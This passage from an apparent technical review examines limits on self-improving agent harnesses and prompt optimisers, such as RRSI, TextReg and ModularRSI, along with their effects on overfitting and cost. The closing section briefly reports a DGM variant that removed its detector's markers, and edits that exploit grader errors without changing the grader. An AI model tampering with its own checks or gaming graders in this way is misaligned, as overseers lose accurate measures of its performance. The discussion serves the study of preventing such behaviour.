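The restriction can also exclude the best configuration. For example, refund answers may improve only when the assistant has both a tool that looks up the customer's country and an instruction to use it. A loop limited to one change at a time will test the tool alone and discard it because the answers don't improve.

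### How RRSI limits its search

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, leave every part of the harness editable but limit how the search proceeds. Their system, whose name stands for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, has four main limits:

1. **A shrinking budget.** In round t of T, a candidate may contain at most b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) changes, as a whole number. A budget that starts at three and ends at one is two at the halfway point. Early candidates can combine changes that only work together, while late ones test a single change.
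2. **A critic.** Before any scoring, a model reads the changed code and rejects it if it contains names, values or answers from the selection tasks. Such a candidate therefore never gets an inflated score.
3. **A limit on noise and cost.** A candidate may not score below the best result so far by more than the noise measured on the unchanged harness. It may use many more tokens only if it brings a clear gain.
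4. **A pruner.** If edits to one kind of component, such as memory, have brought no gain for several rounds, the system tells the editor to remove them.

The editor also sees the results of all earlier edits, so it doesn't keep retrying failed ideas. Xia's team stress that regularisation is only an analogy here, because the procedure doesn't minimise a penalised score.

The largest gain on tasks used in the search was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same harness gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points.

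Separate searches with Opus for coding, office work and engineering design improved scores on all five benchmarks not used in the searches. The gains ranged from 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified to 4.7 on JobBench, a collection of professional tasks. The 4.3-point gain on Frontier-Eng, another of the five, cannot come from exploiting a model grader, because that benchmark scores engineering designs with simulators.

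The published 95% intervals all exclude zero, but they are lopsided. The interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from 1.1 to 4.0 around a gain of 1.8, whereas resampling 500 tasks should give a nearly symmetric one. A complete repetition of every search is more convincing, because scores on the benchmarks not used in the search differed by at most 0.6 points between the two runs.

### What the limits gained and what they cost

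Xia and colleagues tested the effect of the limits by removing them from a search on 120 legal tasks. They measured the finished harnesses on 40 other legal tasks and three benchmarks of other professional work.

| Search | Searched legal tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original harness) | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
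| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All limits (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unlimited search gained 3.4 points on the tasks it searched and 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while RRSI gained 1.1 on the searched tasks and 3.9 on the others. On new legal tasks, the two ended with almost the same score. If the unlimited search had mainly fitted noise, it would have scored lower than RRSI there too. It seems instead to have specialised in legal work or in the way the benchmark grades it. For an agent that does only legal work, the main benefit of the limits would be the lower running cost.

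Harnesses from other systems show this specialisation. On the same legal tasks, Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restated the benchmark's grading scheme. It gained 3.6 points on the tasks used in the search and 0.9 elsewhere. TTHE accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, roughly 1,000 of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. It finished 1.7 points below the original harness on the other benchmarks. Neither harness named any task, so a simple search for copied task names would not have detected the problem.

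RRSI kept four of the 32 edits it evaluated. One made the agent recheck its work for coverage and depth before finishing. The other three added small programs that read the finished file and reported what was missing. Such checks are useful for many kinds of documents.

The comparison removes the limits in groups, so it cannot show how much the shrinking budget or the critic contributed alone. In one coding search, the critic screened 38 candidates and rejected only one, because that candidate's label named the wrong component. The unlimited search also seems to have run only once.

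Other systems use similar budgets. *SkillOpt* (2026) treats the number of edits as a learning rate, which sets the size of each step in ordinary training, and *DUET* (2026) lowers its budget from four edits to two. Liu and Li (2026), in *BioMed Harness*, applied RRSI to an agent for breast-cancer research. They report that its score for carrying out workflows rose by about 23% on development tasks and 41% on held-out ones. Those gains alone do not show what the limits contributed.

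### Prompts that fill up with narrow rules

A prompt can become specialised as it collects exceptions. After a counting mistake, for example, an editor might add that tomatoes are vegetables, not fruits. *TextReg* contrasts this with a broad rule, such as "list every item before counting", which helps with nearly every counting question.

The paper calls the resulting problem prompt distributional overfitting. Let L_train(p) be the error rate of prompt p on the examples used to optimise it, and L_new(p) its error rate on a related but different set of tasks. The gap is

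Δ(p) = L_new(p) − L_train(p),

and a prompt overfits if optimisation lowers L_train while Δ grows. This definition is broad. A prompt that removes 10 points of error on the training examples and 4 points on harder tasks counts as overfitted, although it is better at both. It is more serious when accuracy on the new tasks falls.

*TextReg* measures how wasteful a prompt is by multiplying its length in tokens by 1 − s, where s is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A 40-token prompt whose rules apply to 90% of inputs scores 4, while a 350-token prompt whose rules apply to 40% scores 210.

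Nobody can measure s exactly, so the method controls it indirectly. A model sorts proposed corrections into general rules, patches for single cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. If the prompt has grown by more than 20% in one step, or seems to have become narrower, the model adds advice to shorten or generalise it. This advice does not apply if the correction needs more words.

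The experiments optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. The main comparison is with TextGrad, an optimiser that uses a model's written criticism to direct each rewrite. TextReg's largest advantage for any one model and task was 11.8 points. The table averages accuracy over four small models and four sets of harder puzzles.

| Prompt | Accuracy on harder puzzles (%) |
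|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step prompt, not optimised | 53 |
| TextGrad | 53 |
| TextGrad with a penalty on length | 56 |
| TextGrad with slightly more editing calls than TextReg | 58 |
| TextReg | 60 |

On these puzzles, TextGrad was no better on average than a plain prompt. TextReg's 7-point advantage over TextGrad shrinks to about 2 points when TextGrad gets a similar number of calls to the editing model, so extra computation accounted for much of it. The remaining 2 points are better evidence that the restriction itself helps.

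Prompt length is only part of the explanation. In tests on seven-object puzzles with two of the models, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's final prompts had 160 tokens and reached 47.0% accuracy. Those from a third optimiser, REVOLVE, were shorter, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%.

The restriction had a price on the original task. On new three-object puzzles, TextReg scored about 2 points lower than TextGrad.

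### Answering all the evidence

After reading about one striking failure, an editor may write an edit for that failure alone. *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, groups similar diagnoses, and ranks the proposed changes by how many tasks support them. The editor then receives all the evidence for one change and must write an edit that fits every finding, not just the task that "reads most vividly". The prompt includes a warning that an edit for a single task "has sunk a lineage before". A review of the finished code rejects task names and values tuned to one task.

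No experiment tested this instruction by itself. The full system raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.6% to 52.4%, after learning from 120 tasks outside the benchmark. The score was 50.6% without the comparison of successful and failed attempts, and 48.3% without the checks on finished edits, which include the review.

These differences are uncertain. Each harness attempted the 89 tasks three times, and more than a quarter of the tasks had mixed results. With that much variation, the typical error in comparing two harnesses is about 2.7 points, not counting the error from task selection. The drop of 1.9 points could easily be chance, and the drop of 4.1 points is only suggestive.

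Wu and colleagues also tested limiting which part of the harness each edit may change. Their system divides the harness into five parts, such as tool use and the handling of past conversation. It edits each part separately, starting from the original harness, and then merges the results. An editor that could change the whole harness freely scored 46.4%, and one that edited all five parts together scored 44.2%. Both scored below the original harness, which reached 47.6%.

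The advantage of separate editing is probably real for these harnesses, but restricting where edits can be made may not be the cause. Each part went through three passes over the tasks before a final merging pass, while the other two methods edited one harness for 16 passes. Damage had more time to accumulate under those two methods, and the experiment measured the last version rather than the best.

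The loss from free editing could also be due to chance. The paper's 95% interval of −2.2 to −0.7 points is too narrow. At least five tasks went from never solved to sometimes solved, and at least five went from always solved to sometimes failed. Changes on that scale imply that the interval should extend at least 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, so it would include zero.

### Telling the editor where to look

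The follow-up study by He, described earlier, tested the effect of choosing where to edit separately from the effect of screening finished edits. The instructions had seven parts, one general and one for each category of question. In some runs the editor rewrote all the instructions, and in others it first named one part and changed only that part. Screening allowed up to three attempts and kept the first that did not lower the score on 180 separate questions. The table shows the average change in held-out accuracy, in points.

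| Method | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rewrite | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Whole rewrite with screening | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| One part, chosen by the editor | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| One part with screening | +3.7 | +3.2 |

For Qwen, editing one part with screening beat a whole rewrite by 2.5 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.6), but the screening added no benefit beyond that of editing one part. For Phi, editing one part with screening was no better than a whole rewrite. In a related comparison, Phi's one-part edits made 2.4 points more of the correct answers wrong than its whole rewrites did.

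With Qwen, the advantage of one-part edits came from instructions that again contained the harmful rounding rule. On those instructions, one-part edits gained 7.7 points and whole rewrites gained 3.6. On clean instructions, every method lost a little accuracy.

Restricting where the system may edit can also hint at where the fault is. In one test, Qwen saw a failure from a category unrelated to the rounding rule but could edit only the arithmetic part of the configuration, which contained the rule. It repaired 65% of the held-out answers that the rule had made wrong, compared with 8% when it saw the same failure but could rewrite everything. Most of that benefit probably came from pointing the editor to the fault, which a loop in real use would have to find on its own.

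The agent that queried a shop's database gives a similar result. The 11.2-point gain mentioned earlier came from edits limited to the function or text at fault, while whole rewrites gained 4.4 points. But the restriction relied on knowledge of the correct code, which no ordinary editor has. The narrow edits also broke about 5% of correct answers, while whole rewrites broke only 0.3%, partly because more than half of them left the agent unchanged.

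These differences shrank when Qwen made eight edits in a row and kept those that did not lower the screening score. Starting from the harmful rounding rule, whole rewrites gained 14.5 points, one-part edits gained 13.3, and GEPA gained 14.4 with a similar budget. All three removed the rule. On clean instructions, scores changed by an average of +0.4, +0.6 and −0.3 points, respectively. Eight runs of each loop and four of GEPA may be too few to detect moderate differences, but repeated attempts seem to make up for a poor first choice of which part to edit.

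### Keeping answer formats and graders out of reach

Editing some text can do much harm and little good. In the first of He's two studies, edits could change the line about length and format, and they broke 31% of Qwen's correct answers. In the second study, the program around the model added this line after every edit, and Qwen's edits broke only 5 to 7%.

The fixed line probably explains part of this improvement, because many answers in the first study had failed on length or format. But the second study also divided the instructions into parts, ran the model at higher numerical precision and measured the damage on different questions. Its average includes instructions with the planted rule as well as clean ones. A fixed format is not enough for every model, since Phi's edits still made 13 to 17% of correct answers wrong. He still recommends preventing the editor from changing the answer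 format, so that measured gains and losses reflect performance on the task itself.

A mistake in protected text stays until a person corrects it. If the fixed line required the billing assistant to write amounts in words and the grader required digits, no permitted edit could solve the problem.

The DGM variant that removed its detector's markers shows that the grader needs protection too. Liu and Li keep the tests, scoring rules and analytical tools fixed, and candidate code cannot assign its own score.

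Protecting the grader from changes does not stop other edits from exploiting its existing errors. The rule that made the billing assistant cite a contract clause in every answer is one general sentence in the prompt. It fits within any limit on the amount of editing, mentions no specific task and does not change the grader, so none of these restrictions would block it.
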